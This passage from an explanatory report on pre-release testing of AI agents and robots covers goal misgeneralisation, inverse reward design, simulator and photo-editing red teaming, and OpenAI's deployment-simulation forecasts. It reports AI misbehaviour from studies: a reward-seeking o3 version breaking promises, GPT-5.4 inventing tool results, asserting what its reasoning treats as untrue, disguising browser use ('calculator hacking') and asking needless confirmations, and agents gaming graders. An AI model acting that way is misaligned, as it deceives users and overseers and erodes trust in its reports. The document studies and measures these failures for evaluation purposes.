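Even after moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues could not be sure whether the agent had learned to head right or to head for the wall at the end of each level. To find out, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

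#### How much variety is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

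In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze tasks to test what share of training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one for an agent to learn the right one. In two tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough. An owner therefore can't rely on a standard percentage.

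They also proved that having a small share of training scenarios that separate the two goals may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals differ in a share α of the scenarios. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most α from its average score. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalizes this to any training environment that is ambiguous between goals, which may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

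The same arithmetic applies to tests. If the word and the booking record lead to different actions in only 2 of the airline's 200 test requests, an agent that follows the word still scores 99%. The airline should report the score on those requests separately.

### The same problem in language models

Researchers have since found similar behaviour in agents much closer to commercial products. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running code helps. In one version, they put a tag that looked like a web reference number before every factual question. They then gave the agent each maths problem twice, once with the tag and once without.

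On a set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% with it. Its answers were right 84.4% of the time without the tag and 83.0% with it, so an owner who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. For the airline, a needless search would cost money and might send a passenger's details to an outside service.

Tags suggesting programming had little effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the maths problems, probably because the agent made little progress on those problems in training and so never learned to use the code tool well. If this holds more widely, an owner can't assume that a more capable version will pass a separation test because its predecessor did. The researchers removed the habit by having another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting points for those that weren't.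 The agent then searched in at most 0.3% of tagged maths problems.

#### Goals from earlier training

Most owners build on a model that another firm has trained, and that earlier training can determine which of two goals the model learns from the owner's examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents and then on identical examples that expressed preferences among cheeses. One model generalised from these examples to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things.

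Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the two led to different choices, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

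Replacing 164 of the charter model's examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit won cut its rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. In CoinRun, a similar share of examples that separated the two goals had taught the agent the right one. A few such examples can evidently determine which goal an agent learns, so an owner should check which goal they favour. One mistaken refund policy in a small part of the airline's training data could outweigh all the other material on refunds that the model was trained on.

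Asking the agent about its goal would not have exposed the change, because in ordinary chat the charter models endorsed the charter about equally often whether or not their training included the 164 examples.

### The stated reward as evidence

In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the intended goal, but the agent learned a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user states a goal that imperfectly captures what they intend. Limited test rooms also cause misspecification, because designers have no reason to mention a feature they have never seen.

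Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The evidence is only as good as the environment the designer had in mind. The robot considers many candidates for the intended reward and gives each a probability:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- w is a candidate for the intended reward, written as a list of points for each feature, such as −1 for every square of dirt the robot crosses.
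- w̃ is the reward the designer wrote, and M is the environment she wrote it for.
- P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the written reward.
- φ̃ is the average amount of each feature on the routes that the written reward produces in M, so w·φ̃ is what those routes would be worth if w were the intended reward.
- β is the designer's assumed skill. At 0, the written reward carries no information.
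- Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, where φ is the feature amounts each would produce. Dividing by it turns the scores into probabilities.

#### Lava that is not on the map

On an invented map, a robot can cross a lawn, over two squares of dirt and two of grass, or go round it, over six squares of dirt. It loses 1 point for each square of dirt, and the designer has written a reward that sends it round. The robot considers two candidates, one in which it loses 5 points for each square of grass and one in which it loses 1. To keep the sum short, we assume that she could have written only two rewards, one for each route, and that β is 1.

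If the grass penalty is 5, the robot loses 6 points by going round and 12 by crossing. The designer would then choose the reward that sends the robot round with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%. If the grass penalty is 1, the robot loses 4 points by crossing, and the probability is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%. If the two penalties were equally likely at first, the robot should now assign a probability of 89% to the penalty being 5.

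The designer's map has no lava, so her reward gives lava no points. Because no route on the map crosses lava, a candidate reward that subtracts 10 points for lava fits the written reward exactly as well as one that gives it no points or even adds 10. After applying the formula, the robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before.

On a new map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over ten squares of dirt.

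| Route | If lava costs 10 | If lava costs 0 | If lava earns 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Round the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives over the lava, as does one that averages the three candidates if they are equally likely. A robot that prepares for the worst case takes the detour, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning. Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar squares that turned out to be gold, and they expect a robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

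In the simulated version, lava covered about 5% of the test map, and the cautious robot avoided lava that the literal robot crossed. In another setup, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched on the designer's map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as the target.

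Both robots did worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as a target, which caused the literal robot's errors. For the cautious robot, sorting made the designer's reward harder to match with a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, and the robot had to find that match as well as work out how uncertain it was. Any robot that sorts what it sees into a fixed list of categories could have the same difficulty. The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, which real goals often are not.

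### Finding where plausible rewards disagree

A designer could avoid much of this uncertainty by considering the right environments before release. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe a method that picks them. After each version of the reward, the computer works out which candidates remain plausible and proposes another environment M. It chooses the one with the highest expected information gain:

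gain(M) = H(w now) − average of H(w after the designer's answer for M)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Liao and colleagues used to choose tests for a robot arm. If lava has three equally likely values, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Testing on a map where the designer's answer reveals the right value would remove all 1.58 bits, while testing on another map of dirt and grass would reveal nothing about lava.

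He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. Its reward combined six features, including progress, speed and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than using either random environments or those that looked hardest because cars and cones were close. One useful environment, which a tester looking only for heavy traffic would have skipped, was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

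The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts at their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. Cars using rewards written with the method's help broke the fewest of seven rules, which covered problems such as collisions and leaving the road. In some of the scenarios that experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules, so a search for broken rules would have missed them. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

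The study was small and the driving task simple. The method also works best when the set of possible environments includes everything customers will encounter, so someone still has to include hazards such as lava in the simulator. It also assumes that the car does whatever its reward implies. It can find faults in a written reward, but it would not have caught the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, because that agent's reward was correct. An owner who trains an agent with a reward needs to check both the reward and the trained agent.

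### Separating what customers will separate

The owner can look for features that always occur together in its own data but not in customers' settings, and test the agent on each without the other. The airline can search last year's requests for messages that contain "cancelled" where the booking record shows no cancellation. If the cleaning robot's engineers always scatter dirt in the middle of the room, the robot may have learned to clean the middle, so they should put dirt only along the walls in some runs.

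Before each test, the owner should write down what an agent with each goal would do. If the predictions are the same, the test can't show which goal the agent has. It helps to change one feature and keep the rest the same, as Yang and colleagues did with their tag, and to log the agent's actions as well as its results.

If an agent often follows a wrong goal, a small number of tests will probably reveal it, provided the right and wrong goals call for different actions in those tests. An agent that follows the wrong goal in a quarter of such scenarios has less than a 6% chance of getting through ten independent ones without doing so (0.75¹⁰). The difficulty is knowing which features the tests need to separate.

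### Too many possible goals to test

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, too many to test one at a time, but a single run can separate many pairs by having one feature in each pair on and the other off. If a tester can switch each feature on or off at random before every run, the chance that the two features in any pair have the same setting in all of 20 runs is below 1 in 200.

However, goals can depend on more than two features, and then no test plan is complete. Ten yes-or-no features form 1,024 combinations, and each possible refund rule either grants or denies a refund for each combination. Even if the airline tested 1,000 of them, almost 17 million rules (2²⁴) would fit all the results and differ only on the 24 untested combinations.

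Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that earn reward more often. For example, an agent they rewarded for opening chests went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language-model agent was also drawn to a key that opened nothing. An owner can therefore start by testing whether the agent pursues simple cues or useful intermediate steps instead of the intended goal.

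An agent's choices between some pairs of objects also appear to predict its choices between others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, then offered them 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score for each agent. A larger difference between two objects' scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest.

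That still required many tests, and the patterns may not hold for other agents. Brown and Young's agents generally followed an object's shape more than its colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem.

A third approach is to have a computer search for scenarios in which the agent does much worse than it could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such searches to choose training levels. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained this way learned the right goal when separating levels made up only 1% of the original mix, compared with about 10% for ordinary training. The search failed when the mix contained no separating levels and it could not create them. It also needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In the task with keys and chests, a poor estimate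 made one version do worse than ordinary training. The airline could base that estimate on its clerks' past decisions.

None of these replies helps with a feature that every test shares, such as the grading itself. An agent that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that more varied training may not separate the two agents either, because an agent that predicts the grader correctly scores well everywhere.

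Researchers tried to change a model's beliefs about its grader by training two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. The first set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the second that it rewards honesty. Both copies then got a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An airline that rents its model may not be able to retrain copies this way, so it would have to ask the developer for the results.

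## Can simulated or altered scenes reveal failures before customers do?

The cleaning robot's maker has tested it only in well-lit rooms, but about 35% of customers will run it in dim light. Before sending engineers into dark homes, the maker could darken its existing photographs or run the robot in a simulator. Airlines can similarly test their agents with simulated booking tools, but the evidence in this section comes from robots.

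Artificial scenes can help the firm find conditions in which the robot fails and estimate how often it will fail for customers. The firm can use any scenes to find failures, and one genuine failure is useful even if the scene is unusual. But to estimate a failure rate, the firm needs each kind of scene to appear as often as it does in customers' homes, or a way to correct for the difference.

### Why a search for failures gives no failure rate

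Suppose 1% of customers' homes contain an unstable lamp, and the robot knocks it over in a tenth of its runs there. The robot then causes damage in 0.1% of all runs. If the firm simulates one run in each of 1,000 typical homes, there is a 37% chance that it will see no damage (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it puts the lamp in half of the simulated homes instead, it will see about 50 accidents. This reveals the problem, but the simulated accident rate of 5% is 50 times the rate in customers' homes.

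The firm can correct this with the kind of weights it used for rugs. A home with the lamp gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the 50 accidents count as one in 1,000, or 0.1%. This method, called importance sampling, is also much more precise than ordinary sampling, because the estimate uses 50 accidents instead of about one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work that used it to estimate the safety of driverless cars. They warn that the result can be biased, because it is hard to reproduce the real mix of situations in a simulator.

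The correction requires knowing how common each scene is among customers and how likely the search was to choose it. A search that learns from its own results often can't supply that likelihood, and perhaps nobody knows how common an invented scene is. Without both numbers, the search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Editing photographs to predict failures

Red teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a method that predicts how a change in surroundings will affect a robot without running the robot in the changed setting.

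1. The tester collects camera images from the start of ordinary runs, leaving out any that the robot trained on.
2. An image-editing model changes one thing in each image, for example by adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
3. The robot's control model converts each edited image into a list of numbers, as it does with any camera image. The tester measures how far this list is from the lists for the most similar training images.
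4. If the distance is above a threshold, the tester counts the image as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not anomalies.

The distance between an edited image o and a training image oᵢ is:

distance = 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))

Here φ is the list of numbers. When two lists point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. RoboART averages the distances to the nearest few training images. The lists come from the robot's own control model, so the same edited image can be normal for one robot and an anomaly for another.

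The tester sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged as anomalies equals the robot's known failure rate. The cleaning robot fails in 12% of its test runs, so the firm would choose a threshold that 12% of its ordinary images exceed. If 45 of 100 darkened images exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate in dim light is 55%.

#### How accurate were the predictions?

Anomalies and failures might no longer match in new conditions, so Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They used two control models that each picked up objects about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They tested both in twelve altered conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person standing nearby, and a different table height.

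RoboART's predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one control model and 19 for the other. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the conditions was 0.8 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one model's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter more. An engineer might well have expected the robot to cope with the new height, because the training data had included objects in many positions on the table.

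Each actual success rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance alone can put it off by an average of about 9 points. An error of 10 points is therefore close to the smallest this experiment could have shown, but chance doesn't explain all of the 19-point error. Predictions this rough can help an owner decide what to test next, but they can't replace the test.

Better image editing might not make the predictions much more accurate. When the researchers used real photographs of the altered scenes instead of edited ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. These figures are rough because the researchers had only about 20 real photographs for each condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

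#### Collecting data where the robot is likely to fail

Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to choose new training data for one control model. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success: blue light, a blue table, and the changed table height. After further training, the model succeeded two to seven times as often as before in those conditions, and two to five times as often under the other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data.

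They didn't compare this with an hour of new data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from having more varied data. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison for a robot in a simulated office and found that targeted data helped more.

#### What an edited photograph cannot show

RoboART edits only the camera images, so it would miss the effect of a heavier object or a more slippery floor. Its lighting edits also left shadows unchanged, and an added object could have a different shape in the images from two cameras.

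RoboART uses only the first image of each run. This may be enough for an arm that picks up one object. But a cleaning robot travels through a whole flat, and a photograph from its charging station gives little information about the bedroom. The firm would need images from along the robot's route.

The firm also can't rely on another robot's results. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents 120 simulated tasks for robot arms and reports how lighting affected control models on two simple tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 90% of runs in dim light and in all runs in very bright light. The company's earlier model, π0, succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none in very bright light.

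### Searching for failures in a simulator

Editing photographs tests changes that someone has already thought of, but a search can go further by trying many variations and building on the ones that cause failures. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary the shape of the object that a robot has to handle. Their software moves some points on the surface of a 3D model, holds others fixed and bends the rest smoothly. A simulated robot then tries to handle each new shape from random starting positions. The software keeps the shapes that reduced success the most, alters some of their points again and repeats the test. Testers can run this search without knowing how the control model works, because it uses only the robot's results.

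The search found shapes that made robots worse at grasping household objects, inserting plugs and opening drawers. When the researchers tried some of these shapes with a real robot arm, success fell from 90% to as little as 22.5%. Further training on one of these shapes raised success with it back to as much as 90%.

RoboMD, an earlier method, changes features of the scene instead of the object's shape. According to Goel and colleagues, it uses reinforcement learning to choose the changes, with a reward for making the robot fail. Someone usually has to list the features it may change. A shape search can find shapes that nobody has described, but it doesn't test other changes to the scene, such as a wet floor.

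The 22.5% does not predict customers' results, because the search chose the shape for its difficulty and nobody knows how many customers own such an object. The simulated scores of the worst shapes also tend to exaggerate how bad they are. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time with every shape, and the firm tries 200 shapes ten times each. There is a 72% chance that at least one shape will show four successes or fewer by bad luck alone. The firm should therefore rerun the worst scenes from new starting positions before its engineers try to fix anything.

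### Simulators that generate video

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build a model of every object and its physics. Soft materials, liquids and people are especially hard to model. A video model can instead learn from recordings how scenes usually change and generate what a robot's cameras would show next.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Google's Veo 2 video model further on recordings of robots. The video model receives images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the robot is about to make, and generates the next images. The model that controls the robot uses these images to choose its next movements, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

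The researchers compared the simulator's results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a control model for a two-armed robot, across five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. They also tested the best version with four changes to the scene: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most.

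Across four types of change, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only four data points, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The predicted rates were also lower than the real ones, so an owner who took them literally would have underestimated the robot. That is the safer mistake, but another simulator could overestimate a robot's success.

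The videos also helped explain failures. In one, the robot had to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, which was more familiar from its training. The engineers could not have known from a low score alone whether the robot had trouble gripping the brush or had gone for the wrong object.

Video simulators are especially useful for scenes that would be dangerous to test. In one scene, a simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand near the block. In another, it closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues recreated both scenes with real props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

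The simulator still produces errors, such as objects appearing from nowhere while the robot handles something else. Eight seconds is also far too short to show a robot cleaning a flat.

#### Teaching a video model about failure

Most recordings of robots show successful runs, so a video model may learn to show success even when the robot's movements should lead to failure. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tried to correct this in a video model called HF-WM. They altered recorded movements, for example by opening the gripper too early, and had the model generate videos of the results. They then rewarded it for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically possible. Before this training, the model's videos could show a cup staying in the air after the gripper released it.

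The researchers checked how closely a video followed the robot's movements by using another model to infer the movements from the video. The error was 2% larger on failed runs than on successful ones for HF-WM, compared with 60% larger for the next-best video model.

The next test used 540 real results, from six control models that had each been through the same 90 test sessions. For each result, HF-WM generated a video from the first camera images and the robot's recorded movements, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the predicted rates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

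The robot had already been in each scene, however, so this is not a forecast for a new home. It had chosen its movements from real camera images, and HF-WM only predicted where those movements led. In the Veo simulator, the robot has to choose its movements from generated images, which is harder to simulate but closer to what an owner needs before release.

### What a high correlation leaves out

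The 0.983 figure comes from comparing six control models. The models that did better in reality also did better in the videos, which helps a firm choose among them. The cleaning robot's maker, however, has only one robot and wants to know how it will perform in different homes. A simulator that ranks models perfectly can still be useless for that purpose, as in this invented example, where half of the homes are bright and half are dim.

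| Robot | Real success, bright homes | Real success, dim homes | Real average | Simulated success, bright homes | Simulated success, dim homes | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The simulated averages match the real ones exactly, so the correlation across robots is 1 and the average error is 0. But the simulator does not reproduce any of the 50-point drop in dim light.

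Mistakes about individual runs can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 90 runs, and a judge wrongly passes 15 of the failures and wrongly fails 15 of the successes. The predicted success rate is exactly right, although a third of the verdicts are wrong.

A correlation can also be perfect when the predicted rates are consistently wrong. If three robots actually succeed 20%, 40% and 80% of the time, and a simulator predicts 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is still 1. Agreement by chance is also more likely when only a few robots or models are compared. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab ranked four control models in the same order as RoboArena, a set of real-world tests. Unrelated scores would produce the same order by chance one time in 24.

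An owner with one robot needs to compare its simulated and real results across many settings. Badithela and colleagues did this for π0, which had to put various objects into a box. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59 when the objects could start in any of four positions, but fell to about −0.05 when the researchers left out the hardest position. The robot's average score in the other three positions was 98%, so there was hardly any variation left to predict.

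### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator with a known error can still be useful, because the owner can measure the error in a few real settings and correct for it everywhere. Badithela and colleagues developed a method for this called SureSim. The owner simulates the robot in a large number of settings, picks some of them at random, and tests the real robot there too. The estimate is:

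estimated success = (1/(n + N)) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

- n is the number of settings with both a real and a simulated result, and N is the number with only a simulated one.
- f is the simulated score in a setting, and Y is the real score.
- The first sum covers all n + N settings, and the second covers only the n settings with both results.

Suppose the cleaning robot's maker simulates 760 customers' homes and tests the real robot in 60 of them, chosen at random. The simulated robot succeeds in 82% of runs across all 760 homes. In the 60 homes, the simulated robot succeeds in 80% of runs and the real one in 70%. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the estimate of the real robot's success rate across all 760 homes is 82% − 10% = 72%. This is slightly higher than the 70% from the real runs alone because the 60 homes were, in simulation, a little harder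 than average.

SureSim also gives a confidence interval, using bets like the ones in N-SCORE. There is a bet against each possible value of the true average, and the interval contains the values that the bets don't rule out. The guarantee holds even with few trials or a bad simulator, though a bad simulator can make the interval wider.

#### When simulation saves nothing

With n real trials alone, the variance of the estimated average is Var(Y)/n, where Y is the real score. With SureSim and a very large number of simulated runs, it is about Var(Y − f)/n, where f is the simulated score. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5.

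Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Each estimate used 60 real results and hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones.

| Control model and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
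| Model trained only on a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances in the first row suggest that unlimited simulation could save up to 48% of real trials (1 − 0.054/0.104). The actual saving was smaller, probably because an interval with a strict guarantee for only 60 trials has to be wide.

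The last row is bad news for a firm whose robot is almost ready for release. Such a robot succeeds in nearly every home, so a simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only if it can predict the few homes where the robot will fail. Likewise, when damage is rare, the simulator must predict where it will occur.

SureSim's guarantee also depends on how the owner chooses the settings. If the firm did the real runs in its own ten test rooms, it would learn how wrong the simulator is in those rooms, not in customers' homes. Even the robot arm experiment didn't fully meet this requirement. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from existing collections of 3D models, and the result depends on the two groups of objects being similar.

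The correction is an average over all homes, so it can hide a large error in the dim ones. To detect such an error, the firm would have to visit enough dim homes to calculate a separate correction for them.

### Who decides whether a run succeeded?

People can watch a few hundred runs, but thousands of simulated runs need an automatic judge. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways to judge a robot's behaviour and found that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less it can be trusted.

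A person can usually judge best whether a robot did what the task intended, but human review is slow and expensive. A written rule, such as "the cup is on the plate", takes almost no effort to check in a simulator, which has the exact position of every object. With a real robot, someone has to estimate those positions from camera images. A trained model can assess almost any video but may be wrong about unfamiliar scenes. The option that takes the least effort is a signal from the robot's own control model, such as its confidence, but this mostly measures how familiar the situation is. Confidence can stay high during a failure that the control model doesn't detect.

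Many scoring rules check only the final state of a run, so they miss what happened along the way. In one RoboLab run, the robot dropped a milk jug before it reached the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but the run still counted as a success. RoboLab therefore separately records dropped objects, collisions and attempts to pick up the wrong object. A cleaning robot needs the same kind of record, because a rule that checks only for dirt would pass a run in which the robot cleaned the floor but broke a vase. Yang and colleagues also say that their automatic scoring breaks down on open-ended tasks such as tidying up all the laundry, which people still have to judge.

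According to Wan and colleagues, researchers report robots' success rates much more often than the error rates of the rules used to judge success. Generated video adds another source of error because it can show a success that would not have happened in reality. If a cup sticks to the gripper when it should have slipped, even a perfect judge of the video will overrate the robot.

An owner can also use SureSim's formula to correct the automatic judge, with the judge's verdicts as f and people's verdicts as Y. Suppose the judge passes 91% of 5,000 simulated runs. People then watch a random 200 of these runs and pass 84%, whereas the judge passed 90% of the same 200. The corrected success rate is 91% − (90% − 84%) = 85%. This removes the judge's average error but not the simulator's, which only real runs can reveal.

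The judge's mistakes matter more when the owner uses its scores to search for failures. A rare mistake hardly changes the average of a random sample, but a search for low scores will also pick out scenes where the robot did well and the judge wrongly scored it low. Wan and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where a robot learning to get high scores may find the few situations in which the judge gives them for the wrong behaviour.

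A person should watch every failure that a search reports, and the firm should repeat it with the real robot if that is safe. Failed runs that the judge passes are harder to notice because the search doesn't report them. To catch these mistakes, people also need to watch a random sample of the runs that the judge passed.

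## Can replayed customer traffic predict how a software agent will behave?

A robot maker has to rent, build or simulate homes for its tests. The owner of a software agent often has better test material in its word-for-word records of what customers have asked. Suppose the airline wants to switch its refund agent, in use for a year, to a newer language model. It could take last month's conversations, remove the old agent's replies and see what the new model would have written instead.

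In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Sample recent conversations. The owner picks customer messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The candidate model answers each message in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
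3. Audit the new replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the owner's list.
4. Freeze the predicted rates. The owner fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. Check the forecasts after release. The owner runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model.

Because the sample is random, it has the same mix of requests as the recent traffic, so the owner doesn't have to reweight the results. It also contains features that nobody listed. For example, the airline's records include a passenger's message saying "I cancelled my holiday because I was ill", even if no tester thought of it.

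The simulation stops after one new reply because the real customer never saw or answered it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims that the model was still working in the background. Another model graded the replies. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that other firms had built on OpenAI's models. The airline's agent would be software of this last kind, so it would need its own forecasts.

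The results for GPT-5.4 include both close forecasts and bad misses. These are five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
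| Stating as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows the largest forecasting error. Williams and colleagues predicted that this behaviour, which they call calculator hacking, would become less common, but its rate tripled, reaching 21 times their forecast. An owner who had assumed no change would have been much closer.

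Deployment simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates that both methods could predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. In three of the difficult prompts' six misses, the old and new models both scored zero failures on extremism, so the prompts gave no direction.

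An owner learns which rates have changed that much only after release. When small changes count too, deployment simulation still does better than the difficult prompts, but by a smaller margin, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16.

To compare the forecasts of actual rates, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the result:

loss = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation had a lower loss than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower. It had the lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Two forecasts that were far too low raised its average loss the most. The largest contribution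 came from the forecast for statements that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue, and the second largest from the forecast for calculator hacking.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases it studied, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. An airline could plan its staffing around errors of that size, but it could not rely on such a forecast to rule out a serious problem, because the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

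The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not all made before release. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on 6 March 2026. After the release, they improved their simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison. The first set of forecasts did no better than assuming unchanged rates either.

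#### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

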